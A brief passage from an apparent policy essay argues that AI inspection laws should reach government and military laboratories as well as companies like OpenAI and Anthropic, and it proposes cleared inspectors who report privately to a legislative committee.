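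The government's own projects need inspection too. A public agency endangered the people who lived downwind of the Nevada tests, and the courts would not make it pay. A law that sent inspectors into OpenAI and Anthropic but kept them out of military laboratories would leave some of the most dangerous systems unexamined. Officials would probably cite national security to keep inspectors out, and some details would deserve secrecy, but inspectors with security clearance could still report privately to a legislative committee.
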